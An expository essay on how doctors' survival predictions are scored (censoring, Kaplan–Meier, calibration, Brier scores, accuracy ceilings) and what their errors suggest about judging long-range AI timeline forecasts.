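# What doctors' survival predictions teach about long-range forecasts of AI

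## What a prognosis predicts and how it is scored

A prognosis is a prediction of the course of an illness. For someone with a terminal disease, it is mainly a prediction of how long that person will live. Doctors routinely make such predictions, mostly from experience and judgement. Because people with advanced illness often die within months, researchers have been able to compare predictions with dates of death in thousands of cases. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have no record of that size, and many of the dates they have predicted are still in the future.

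The two kinds of forecast have the same form, though. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, most of whom estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. A doctor forecasts the time from diagnosis to death, and these researchers forecast the time from the survey to a technical achievement. Statisticians treat both as a time until an event. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses "survival time" as the generic name for any such interval, including the time from remission to relapse.

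Deaths are easier to recognise than AI milestones. Clark and colleagues advise researchers to pick an event that nobody can misclassify, and for that reason they prefer death from any cause to death from one disease. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An outsider would have trouble observing that preference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled professionals at non-physical work) exists, and the year they expect this if it happens. The two-part question also allows for an event that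 never comes, which doctors don't have to consider when they predict death.

### Ten patients

Suppose a hospital follows ten patients from diagnosis for up to two years. Eight of them die. Patient G joins late and is still alive when the study closes ten months later. Patient J is still alive after the full two years.

| Patient | Months observed | At last observation | Estimated share of the group still alive |
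|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | dead | 90% |
| B | 2 | dead | 80% |
| C | 3 | dead | 70% |
| D | 4 | dead | 60% |
| E | 6 | dead | 50% |
| F | 8 | dead | 40% |
| G | 10 | alive | 40% |
| H | 11 | dead | 27% |
| I | 15 | dead | 13% |
| J | 24 | alive | 13% |

The last column, plotted against time, is the group's survival curve, which shows the share still alive at each point. It starts at 100% and drops at each death. The median survival is the time by which half the group has died, here six months. Doctors and statisticians usually prefer the median to the mean because survival times are lopsided, with many early deaths and a few very late ones. If J lived another ten years, the median would still be six months.

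G and J are censored, meaning the hospital knows only that they were alive when last observed. The two obvious ways of handling them both underestimate survival. Leaving them out gives a group of eight, half of whom were dead by month four, so the median falls from six months to four. Counting them as dead on the day they were last observed gives a mean survival of 8.4 months, which is too low because both were alive on that day.

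The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each death, the statistician multiplies the previous share alive by the fraction of patients still under observation who got through it:

S(now) = S(before) × (1 − deaths now / patients still under observation)

At month eight, five patients are under observation and one dies, so the share alive falls from 50% to 50% × 4/5 = 40%. G leaves at month ten, which doesn't change the share. At month eleven, three patients remain and one dies, so the share falls to 40% × 2/3, or about 27%. The calculation therefore counts G until month ten, when G was last known to be alive. The method assumes that patients who leave the study have the same prospects as those who stay, which is false if patients withdraw because they are getting worse.

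The fractions in this calculation estimate the hazard, the rate at which the event happens among those to whom it has not yet happened. The estimate was one in three in month eleven and zero in month five. The zero is due more to the small size of the group than to the disease, and statisticians normally smooth such figures. Larger groups give more informative estimates. Among 825 women in Edinburgh with ovarian cancer, Clark and colleagues found that the hazard was high in the first year after diagnosis and then fell, so a woman who had survived that year faced a lower monthly risk than she had at the start.

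AI forecasters also use hazards. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson built around the chance that AGI arrives next year, given that it has not arrived yet. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) for the next year after N years without success. Counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference founded the field, 65 such years had passed by 2021, so the chance for 2022 was 1/67, about 1.5%. Multiplying the yearly chances of no AGI gives a survival curve, as with the patients. The rule is crude because it implies that, at the time of the conference, AGI had a one-half chance of arriving within a year. Davidson's model was designed largely to fix that problem.

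An AI milestone that has not yet arrived is censored, just as patient J is. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived leaves out the slow ones and makes AI progress look faster than it is.

### How long, or how likely

*Case report* lists three ways to ask a doctor for a prognosis: how long the patient will live, whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died by a certain date, and how likely the patient is to live until then. Doctors answer the first question with a time estimate, a single length of time such as "three months", and the third with a probability estimate, such as "a 30% chance of being alive in June".

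A survival time and a probability of survival can be read off the same survival curve. One can start from 50% and find six months, or start from six months and find 50%. In practice, a time estimate is more ambiguous than a probability. A doctor who says "six months" may mean the median, the most likely month, or a cautious figure that the patient will probably outlive, and few doctors say which. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, avoid this ambiguity for statistical models by using the median of each patient's predicted curve as the time estimate.

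Time estimates and probability estimates also need different scoring. Researchers can measure the error of a time estimate in months, or count the estimate as accurate if it is close enough. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes one criterion in use, which accepts any estimate from 0.67 to 1.33 times the actual survival. For a patient who lived six months, that means any estimate between four and eight months. A single probability estimate can't be scored this way, because if a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of surviving and the patient survives, that does not prove the doctor wrong. Some studies, such as *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, collect both kinds of estimate from the same people, so researchers can compare them on one set of patients.

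Surveys of AI researchers contain the same split. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two wordings are logically equivalent, but respondents answered them differently on every prediction question. The researchers found no clear guidance on which wording gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two. The later survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept both wordings and assigned them at random.

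### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

A hypothetical doctor predicts exactly twice the true survival time for every patient. She predicts 2 months for patient A, 4 for B, 12 for E and 30 for I. She also predicts 40 months for G, who will eventually live 20, and 60 for J, who will eventually live 30.

The doubling doctor ranks her patients perfectly. Discrimination is the ability to put cases in the right order of risk, even if the predicted numbers are wrong, and its usual measure is the c-statistic. For survival times, this is the share of pairs that the forecaster ordered correctly, among all pairs of patients whose order of death is known. Ten patients make 45 pairs. When the study closes, three pairs are undecided because G might die before or after H, I and J. The doctor ordered the other 42 correctly, so her c-statistic is 1, the maximum. Guessing gives about 0.5. For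 a yes-or-no outcome, such as death within six months, each pair has one patient who died and one who did not, and the c-statistic is also called the area under the ROC curve.

Her numbers are terrible guidance for a patient because they are poorly calibrated. Predictions are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 30% chance of dying should die. Similarly, if a doctor's time estimates are medians, about half the patients should outlive them, but none of her patients does. Half the group had died by six months, although her figures implied this would take twelve.

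The c-statistic cannot detect this, because it uses only the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the c-statistic, but even a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe enough to skip advanced surgery.

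Real models show a milder version of the problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with a c-statistic of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 with QRISK2.

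The doubling doctor's error is so regular that, once someone notices it, it is easy to correct by halving her predictions. Adjusting a forecaster's numbers for past errors is called recalibration. This kind of correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot fix a poor ranking.

However, noticing the error takes many cases, and a timeline for one AI milestone provides only one. This makes the shorter-range questions in AI surveys useful. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones and pointed out that many were forecast to be reached within the following decade, soon enough to test the forecasters.

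### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − outcome)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability of the event, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) notes that many studies of physicians' judgement have used the score. To score a survival forecast, one first has to fix a date, since a patient who is alive at six months may be dead at twelve.

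Five of the ten patients, A, B, C, D and E, died within six months, so the base rate b for that event, the share of patients to whom it happened, is 0.5. A doctor had given A, B, C, D and F an 80% chance of dying in that time and everyone else a 20% chance. Her forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for eight patients, each adding (0.2)² = 0.04, and on the wrong side for E and F, each adding (0.8)² = 0.64. The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16.

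That figure means little without a comparison, and the usual one is a forecaster who states the base rate every time. Such a forecaster scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 here. The skill score is the share by which someone improves on that:

Skill score = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

This doctor's skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate, and a negative score is worse than the base rate. The table compares her with three colleagues. Two of them sort the patients into the same two groups as she does but assign them different probabilities, and the third gives every patient the same probability.

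| Stated chance of death within six months | c-statistic | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.36 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 40% or 10% | 0.80 | 0.245 | 0.02 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 |

The doctor who halves the probabilities ranks patients as well as the first doctor does, and loses nearly all the benefit. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews a way of taking the Brier score apart, the Murphy decomposition, that accounts for these differences:

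Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − resolution

Calibration error is the average, over all patients, of the squared gap between a patient's forecast and the share who died among patients given that same forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. For each of the first three doctors, 80% of the patients given the higher figure died, as did 20% of the rest, so all three have a resolution of 0.09. Their calibration errors are 0, 0.04 and 0.085. The doctor who says 50% for everyone scores zero on both measures.

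Base rates matter most when the forecasters have seen different patients. Yates imagines diagnostician A with a Brier score of 0.13 and diagnostician B with 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of A's patients had the disease, so forecasting 10% every time would have scored 0.09, which is better than A did. B did better than the constant forecast, which would have scored about 0.25 because 45% of B's patients had the disease. Measured against these constant forecasts, the skill scores are −0.44 for A and 0.07 for B. Almost any low forecast looks accurate when the event is rare, so a raw Brier score is close to uninterpretable without its base rate.

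### Calibrated and useless

If half of a doctor's patients die, she can be perfectly calibrated by giving every patient a 50% chance of dying. But her forecasts don't distinguish one patient from another, so they couldn't help a hospital decide whom to treat first. Calibration compares a forecast with the death rate among everyone who received it, so a doctor who gives everyone the same forecast only needs to know the overall rate.

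Checking whether the average forecast matches the base rate is an even weaker test. Suppose a doctor gives a 0% chance of death to the five patients who die and 100% to the five who live. His average forecast of 50% matches the base rate exactly, but he is wrong about every patient and his skill score is −3. Van Calster and colleagues call this "mean calibration" and rank it lowest of four levels of calibration. The level most people have in mind, where 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, is two levels higher.

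Survival curves for whole populations have the same limitation. Haider and colleagues show one for stage-4 stomach cancer with a median of 11 months, which may be right for the group but was far off for two patients with the disease. Using age, blood tests and other details, their model predicted a median of 20.2 months for one and 2.6 months for the other, and both died close to the predicted times.

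How much discrimination a forecaster can achieve also depends on the patients. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people, gave each a true risk, and determined at random, according to that risk, who had the event. A forecaster who stated those true risks would be perfectly calibrated and unable to improve. This ideal forecaster's c-statistic was only 0.67 when the risks formed a bell curve around 50%, but 0.93 when most people had a risk near 0 or 100%. A doctor with a c-statistic of 0.67 could therefore be a mediocre forecaster whose patients differ widely in risk, or a perfect one whose patients have similar risks.

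## How far doctors' time estimates miss

For 130 days in 1996, five hospice programmes in Chicago told researchers about each patient they admitted. The researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had left to live. *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared the estimates of 343 doctors with the dates of death of their 468 patients. The doctors gave their estimates to a researcher rather than to the patient, so they had little reason to soften them.

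Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont used the criterion of 0.67 to 1.33 times the actual survival, which accepts 16 to 32 days for a patient who lived 24. By this standard, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. (The paper's methods section divides actual survival by predicted survival instead, which would accept 18 to 36 days for the same patient. The conclusions held up when the researchers tried other cut-offs.)

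The average overestimate given in the paper's summary is a factor of 5.3. This is the mean of 468 ratios of predicted to actual survival, one for each patient, and averaging ratios exaggerates how much doctors overestimate. If a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one lives 10 days and the other 90, one estimate is three times too long and the other three times too short. The errors balance, but the ratios are 3 and 0.33, and their mean is 1.67. Very early deaths push the mean up further. If a doctor predicts two months and the patient dies the next day, the ratio is about 60.

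The error is smaller when measured by medians. For the 326 cancer patients in the Chicago study, *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) gives a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days, a factor of about three.

Christakis and Lamont also found that the mean ratio was 8 for patients who died within 30 days and 0.7 for those who lived more than 180 days. *Accuracy of survival prediction by palliative radiation oncologists* (2005) reports a similar pattern at a radiotherapy clinic in Toronto. Specialists there overestimated survival by an average of 22 weeks when the patient died within 12 weeks, and underestimated it by 23 weeks when the patient lived more than a year.

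Even a perfectly calibrated doctor would appear too hopeful about her sickest patients and too gloomy about the rest. If ten similar patients have a median survival of six months and she predicts six months for each, her estimate will be too long for the five who die first and too short for the other five. To test for bias, researchers have to group patients by the doctor's prediction, which was known at the time, rather than by how long they lived. In Chicago, the mean ratio of predicted to actual survival was 1.9 among patients whom doctors gave 30 days or less, and almost 19 among those whom they gave more than 180 days.

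### Too long, but in roughly the right order

Glare and colleagues pooled 1,563 predictions from eight studies of terminal cancer in Britain, Italy and the United States, including the Chicago one. The median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29. A quarter of the predictions were right to within a week, and 61% to within four weeks. Doctors overestimated by at least four weeks in 27% of cases and underestimated by that much in 12%.

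In the pooled data, when doctors estimated six months or less, no more than one in four patients outlived the estimate. If the estimates were unbiased medians, about half would have.

The same predictions put patients in a reasonable order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. If survival times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this corresponds to ordering roughly 70% of pairs of patients correctly. For predictions of up to six months, actual median survival also rose fairly steadily with predicted survival, so patients given four months to live typically lived longer than those given two.

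A doctor can correctly predict which patients will die sooner but still get the dates wrong, because the two tasks require different knowledge. To rank two patients, she has to notice that one is eating less, is weaker or is no longer responding to treatment. To give a date, she also has to know how many weeks patients in that condition usually live. The doubling doctor is an extreme case of having the first kind of knowledge without the second. Real doctors resemble her, but their errors are less consistent. Glare and colleagues conclude that doctors' predictions discriminate between patients but are poorly calibrated, and that calibration most needs improvement.

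The correlation between predicted and actual survival also depends on which kind of correlation is used. Christakis and Lamont reported a correlation of 0.28, whereas Glare and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.50 for the cancer patients in the same study. Part of the gap may come from the different set of patients, but a few very large misses can also affect an ordinary correlation much more than a rank correlation.

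Glare and colleagues found that when doctors predicted more than six months, a longer estimate no longer went with longer survival. The patients in this finding were close to death, and half died within about a month. A doctor who gave such a patient a year had usually misjudged the case badly, and it made little difference whether she said nine months or eighteen. Doctors may still be able to predict survival beyond six months in healthier patients. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports eight Korean oncologists' survival estimates for 200 outpatients, half of whom lived longer than 7.6 months. The estimates had a c-statistic of 0.82 for separating patients who died within 48 weeks from those who did not.

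The pooled averages need some caution because Glare and colleagues judged all eight studies open to bias, half of them seriously, and the results differed too much between studies for a full meta-analysis. In seven of the eight, the median prediction was too long. The exception was a small British study from 1985, in which doctors predicted a median of 81 days and patients lived a median of 120.

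### What halving the estimates would fix

Colin Murray Parkes found similar optimism among doctors in 1972. In a commentary printed with the Chicago paper, he wrote that halving all the predictions would have made them "marginally more accurate". The published counts allow a rough estimate of the effect.

Halving every estimate the Chicago doctors made would have removed most of the bias. Since 55% of the estimates were more than double the actual survival, the patients would have split almost evenly, with 55% still dying before the new predicted date and 45% reaching it.

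Halving every estimate would have changed the share of accurate ones much less, because it lowers the centre of the estimates without changing their scatter relative to the truth. All 92 estimates that had been within a third of the truth would have become too short. About 39 others, which had been too long but no more than double the truth, would have become accurate. For the total number of accurate estimates to rise, halving would also have had to correct at least 54 of the 256 estimates that were more than double, and it could correct only those that were not much more than double.

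The right divisor also varies between groups of patients. Matching the median prediction to the median survival would mean dividing by about 3.2 for the Chicago cancer patients and about 1.4 for the pooled data. Halving the pooled predictions would change their median from 13 days too long to 8 days too short. In the 1985 British study, where patients outlived the estimates, halving would have made the errors considerably larger. Glare and colleagues note that patients typically lived 30% less time than predicted, but they advise doctors against routinely multiplying their estimates by 0.7.

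Parkes mentioned halving doctors' estimates to show how little doctors had improved in 27 years, not as a remedy. He wanted them to stop guessing and use statistical scores.

Researchers later repeated the 2005 study at the Toronto clinic. *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction* (2018) covers 172 patients seen there between 2014 and 2017. The median prediction was 28.5 weeks, and the median survival was 12.9. The average overestimate had grown from 12.3 weeks to 19. The later group included fewer patients with lung cancer, whose survival may be easier to predict because the disease usually kills sooner, so the comparison doesn't prove that the doctors got worse. But it gives no sign that they got better, and their estimates didn't improve when they saw the same patient again.

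### Why reported accuracy runs from 23% to 78%

*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies with more than 12,000 estimates by doctors, nurses and other clinicians. In some studies, clinicians chose a time band, such as "one to six months". In others, researchers sorted open answers into right and wrong afterwards. The share of correct answers in these studies ranged from 23% to 78%.

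Much of this range has little to do with the clinicians' skill. The share of the Chicago estimates that counted as accurate was 20% if an estimate had to be within a third of the actual survival, 34% if it could be off by a factor of two, and 42% if the patient had to die within a month of the predicted date. The last rule is very lenient for people this ill, because if a patient lived 24 days, any estimate up to nearly eight weeks counts as accurate.

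When clinicians choose from a list, the position and width of the bands matter more than their number. White and colleagues' review includes two studies with two bands and two with seven:

| Bands offered or used in scoring | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Under or over one year | 78% |
| Under or over four weeks | 32% |
| Seven bands, from under a month to over ten years | 73% |
| Seven time points, from 24 hours to six months | 34% |

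One of the bands in the third row runs from two to five years, so a clinician who chooses it will be right if the patient dies at any point in those three years. In the last row, the first two options are a day apart. The 32% in the second row is lower than you would expect from a coin toss, which suggests that the clinicians strongly favoured one answer and that it was usually wrong.

Records from London show the effect of wide bands on a much larger scale. For *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023) analysed 98,187 records in which a clinician had entered the patient's likely prognosis as "days", "weeks", "months", "year" or "years". They merged the last two and counted 62% of the entries as correct, 23% as too long and 15% as too short. That is three times the accuracy in Chicago. However, 56% of the entries were for a year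 or more, and these were correct 83% of the time, since a prediction of that length counted as correct whether the patient lived thirteen months or ten years. "Days" was correct in 74% of cases. "Weeks" and "months", which could be either too long or too short, were each correct in only 32%.

A high score can also reflect the base rate. Kim and colleagues found that 33.5% of the Korean oncologists' time estimates were within a third of the actual survival time. When they used the same estimates to predict whether patients would live 12 weeks, accuracy was 83%. But 163 of the 200 patients lived that long, so predicting that everyone would have been right 81.5% of the time. The oncologists predicted death within 12 weeks for only about half of the patients who died in that period.

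*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent review, covers an even coarser question, which is whether clinicians would be surprised if a patient died, usually within a year. It pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all. The clinicians had correctly flagged 69% of the patients who died. This figure can't be compared with the 20% from Chicago, because these clinicians did not estimate how long each patient would live.

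White and colleagues also found no group of clinicians that consistently predicted better than others. Of the 17 studies that compared groups, seven found no difference, and the rest contradicted one another. In one study, oncologists and nurses did better than general practitioners. In another, general practitioners did slightly better than hospital doctors. A third found that nurses and junior doctors did better than consultants, but in a fourth, more experienced oncologists were more accurate. Christakis and Lamont found fewer errors among the most experienced quarter of doctors, but only after they adjusted for other characteristics of the doctors and patients. Two studies suggested that a team's joint estimate is more accurate than one clinician's.

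A doctor's confidence in an estimate is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The Korean oncologists stated how sure they were of each estimate. Of the estimates they made with 70% to 100% confidence, 31% were accurate, compared with 35% of those they made with 40% to 60% confidence.

### Which patients enter the count

The Korean study is the clearest case of doctors underestimating survival. The oncologists' estimates were too short for 43.5% of patients and too long for 23%. These were outpatients, and most could still look after themselves, whereas the typical Chicago patient spent more than half the day in bed.

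But the study's entry rule accounts for much of this result. Kim and colleagues enrolled only patients whom the oncologists expected to live less than a year. If a patient lived longer than 18 months, any estimate under a year was more than a third too short and counted as an underestimate. Among the 87 patients whose survival the oncologists underestimated, the median survival was 19.7 months, so about half of the underestimates were unavoidable. Without them, underestimates would be about as common as overestimates. The rule also excluded the patients whom the oncologists expected to live longest, and some of those expectations must have been too high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have biased the estimates downwards.

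Leaving out survivors has the opposite effect, making doctors look more optimistic than they were. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Chow, James and colleagues, 2011) cites a North American trial of radiotherapy for bone pain with 908 patients. The doctors' median prediction was 12 months, and the 618 patients who had died had lived a median of 6.5 months. That comparison leaves out the patients who were still alive. The paper gives a median survival for all 908 of 42 weeks, just under ten months, so the doctors were too optimistic by about two months, not five and a half. The later Toronto study has the same weakness, because it included only patients with a recorded date of death.

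This problem is much smaller in Chicago, where Christakis and Lamont had dates of death for 96% of the patients they surveyed. A limit on expected survival can't explain their results either. Julia Smith points out in another commentary on the paper that patients qualified for hospice care only if they were expected to live six months or less. A limit like that should hold estimates down, as it did in Korea, yet most of the Chicago estimates were still too long. For 55 of the 468 patients, the doctor gave the researchers an estimate of more than 180 days.

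Published accuracy figures also leave out vague predictions, because they cover only doctors who give a definite estimate, either on their own or when a researcher asks for one. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* describes 620 hospital patients with cancer who had moved to supportive care alone. Doctors had recorded no prognosis for 36 of them, and for another 119 they had used words that the researchers could not turn into a number.

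### When the estimates are too short

White and colleagues' table of open-ended estimates has five entries in which the median prediction was too short, but two of the table's rows appear to contain mistakes. The largest underestimate, 86 days, comes from a 2005 Toronto study. The Toronto researchers subtracted predicted survival from actual survival, got an average of −12.3 weeks (86 days), and concluded that the doctors were too optimistic. White's review seems to have reversed the sign. The other doubtful row gives a median survival of 21 days for a 1985 British study, which can't be right because the middle half of those patients lived between 43 and 180 days. If the median was 120 days, as Glare and colleagues report, the doctors' estimate was 39 days too short rather than 60 days too long.

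That leaves the British study as the only large underestimate in the table. In the other four entries, the gap was between 1 and 14 days. The 14-day gap came from a study in which patients lived a median of 42 days, between the lower estimate of 28 days and the upper estimate of 84.

Better evidence that doctors are not generally optimistic comes from patients with longer to live. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists about 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, whose median survival was 12 months. The oncologists estimated how long a typical patient of that kind would live, and how long in the best and worst cases, and their estimates were well calibrated. In *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn also disputed that doctors make large and systematically optimistic errors.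 They said the claim seemed to conflict with their experience in SUPPORT, a project that had predicted survival over periods of up to six months.

The direction of error also depends on the disease. In the London records, Orlovic and colleagues took "months" to mean at least 60 days but less than a year. Among cancer patients with that prognosis, 39% died sooner and 23% lived longer. Among those with dementia or frailty, 21% died sooner and 54% lived longer, and the figures for heart disease were similar, at 24% and 50%. Nearly all the classic studies are of cancer, so the optimism found in them may not extend to illnesses with a slower and less regular decline.

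### How large the error is, and in which direction

The most direct comparison is between studies that all tested whether an estimate fell within a third of the actual survival. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarises two Japanese studies that can be compared with those from Chicago and Korea in this way. One followed 2,036 patients of palliative care services, which treat the symptoms of people with incurable illness. The other used oncologists' estimates for 101 patients whom hospitals had referred to a hospice.

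| Patients | Accurate | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, hospice admissions | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Japan, hospice referrals | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| Japan, palliative care services | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Korea, cancer outpatients | 33.5% | 23% | 43.5% |

In every group, between a fifth and a third of the estimates were accurate, although some of the remaining error is unavoidable because similar patients live for different lengths of time. The groups differ far more in whether estimates are too long or too short than in how often they are wrong. For cancer patients with weeks or a few months to live, there is strong evidence that doctors overestimate survival, and the median estimate was typically between one and a half and three times the median survival. White and colleagues' rough pooling, which they advise readers to treat with caution, falls inside that range, at 44 days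 predicted against 25 observed. Estimates were not consistently too optimistic for patients likely to live a year or more, or for those with dementia or heart disease. Halving every estimate would therefore help with the first group but could easily make estimates for the others worse.

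## The limit on single dates, and how outliers are handled

The statisticians Henderson and Keiding, in *Individual survival time prediction using statistical models* (2005), doubted that the statistical scores Parkes favoured would help individual patients much. They argued that survival is so uncertain that even the best analysis can't produce a single number of real use to one patient. A Danish version of their paper from the same year illustrates this with 272 people with lung cancer whose doctors had predicted how long they would live.

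Henderson and Keiding used Parkes's criterion, under which a prediction is a "serious error" if it is less than half or more than double the actual survival. The doctors made serious errors for 49% of the patients. Henderson and Keiding then tried a Cox model, the usual statistical method for such data, which multiplies a hazard shared by all patients by a factor that depends on each patient's characteristics. They included age, sex, activity level, loss of appetite, hoarseness and whether the cancer had spread. These characteristics clearly mattered, since a 70-year-old man with a poor activity score, no appetite and a hoarse voice had 2.5 times the hazard of a typical patient. Yet 52% of the model's predictions were serious errors. The best model they could find added the doctor's prediction to these characteristics, and 47% of its predictions were still serious errors.

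Henderson and Jones, in *Prediction in Survival Analysis*, had also compared doctors with models on two groups of lung cancer patients, and found that neither predicted survival well. *Accuracy of point predictions in survival analysis* (Henderson, Jones and Stare, 2001) argues mathematically that poor prediction is "inherent to standard survival models" with realistic numbers. For the survival curves that doctors usually see, even a correct model would make serious errors about half the time.

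### The best possible date

In the simplest case, a patient's hazard is a constant λ, and the chance of being alive at time t is e^(−λt).

A doctor names one date, and researchers count it as accurate if the patient's actual survival falls in a band around it. Call the lower limit of the band a and the upper limit ra, so that r is the ratio between them. The patient dies inside the band with probability

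e^(−λa) − e^(−λra)

Write x for e^(−λa), the chance that the patient lives to the lower limit. The probability is then x − x^r. By naming an earlier or later date, the doctor can choose any x between 0 and 1. If she goes too early, the patient will probably outlive the band, and if she goes too late, the patient will probably die before it starts. The best choice is where the slope, 1 − r·x^(r−1), is zero, which gives x = r^(−1/(r−1)). Putting this back into x − x^r gives the ceiling:

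Highest possible share accurate = r^(−1/(r−1)) − r^(−r/(r−1))

The ceiling doesn't depend on the hazard λ, so it is the same for a patient with a median survival of two weeks as for one with a median of two years. Even a doctor who knows the hazard exactly can't exceed it.

Under the Chicago criterion, actual survival had to be between about 0.75 and 1.5 times the estimate, so r is 2. Then x is 1/2, and the ceiling is 1/2 − 1/4 = 25%. If an estimate may be off by a factor of two either way, r is 4 and the ceiling is 47%. At least 53% of estimates would then be serious errors, which is close to Henderson's "about half".

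If each Chicago patient's risk of death had stayed constant over time, a doctor who knew that risk exactly would still have missed on 75% of the estimates by the stricter criterion, while the real doctors missed on 80%. In that case, most of what the study counted as inaccuracy was random variation in survival times that no forecaster could have predicted.

Unavoidable spread can't explain the size of the doctors' bias toward overestimating survival. A doctor who gave every such patient the correct median would have 41% of her estimates too long, 24% accurate and 35% too short. In Chicago, 63% of estimates were too long and 17% too short.

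The best-scoring estimate is a third longer than the median, because with x at 1/2 the band begins at the median. A doctor who always gave this estimate would have 50% of her estimates too long and only 25% too short. The scoring rule therefore rewards optimism, but the gain over giving the median is only one percentage point.

Real hazards usually rise or fall over time. The Weibull distribution is a common way to allow for this. It gives the chance of being alive at time t as e^(−(λt)^k), where the hazard is constant if the shape k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Raising every survival time to the power k makes the hazard constant and changes the ratio between the limits of the band from r to r^k, so the same formula gives the ceiling with r^k in place of r.

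| Shape k | Hazard | Ceiling, within a third | Ceiling, within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | constant | 25% | 47% |
| 1.5 | rising | 37% | 65% |
| 2 | rising faster | 47% | 78% |
| 3 | rising faster still | 65% | 92% |

Some doctors have exceeded the 25% ceiling for a constant hazard. In the Japanese palliative care services, 35% of estimates were within a third of the actual survival, which is very unlikely to be luck with 2,036 patients. If those patients' survival times followed Weibull distributions, k would have to be at least about 1.4. So 25% is a useful benchmark for a group with widely spread survival times, but doctors can do better with patients whose illness follows a more regular course.

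### What would raise the ceiling

Two hospital wards could have the same constant-hazard survival curve but different limits on how often a doctor can predict the date of death correctly. Suppose every patient on the first ward faces the same risk of death every day, and who dies is a matter of chance. The ceiling there is 25%. On the second ward, each patient's illness runs a fixed course, short for some and long for others, so a doctor who could recognise each patient's course would be right every time.

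*Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that survival data with incomplete information about the patients can't reveal any individual's hazard over time. A hazard estimated from a group is an average over whoever is still alive, even if all the patients have the same recorded characteristics. When the hazard fell among the Edinburgh women with ovarian cancer, for instance, each woman's own risk may have been falling, or the women at highest risk may have died first.

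The limit therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to permanently dividing prediction error into reducible and irreducible parts. Error that looks irreducible with today's measurements may shrink with better ones, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is true randomness. On this view, Henderson and Keiding's conclusion is too strong if it is about human survival as such. Their data support only the narrower claim that the facts doctors usually record are not enough.

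In the lung cancer data, those facts helped distinguish patients by risk but hardly narrowed anyone's range. For a patient of typical risk, survival had an 80% chance of falling between 34 days and 22 months. A constant hazard with a median of seven months would give almost the same range, 32 days to 23 months. For a high-risk patient, the 80% range was 14 days to nine months. The model had shifted the curve towards earlier deaths but left it about as wide in proportion, and such a shift doesn't change the ceiling.

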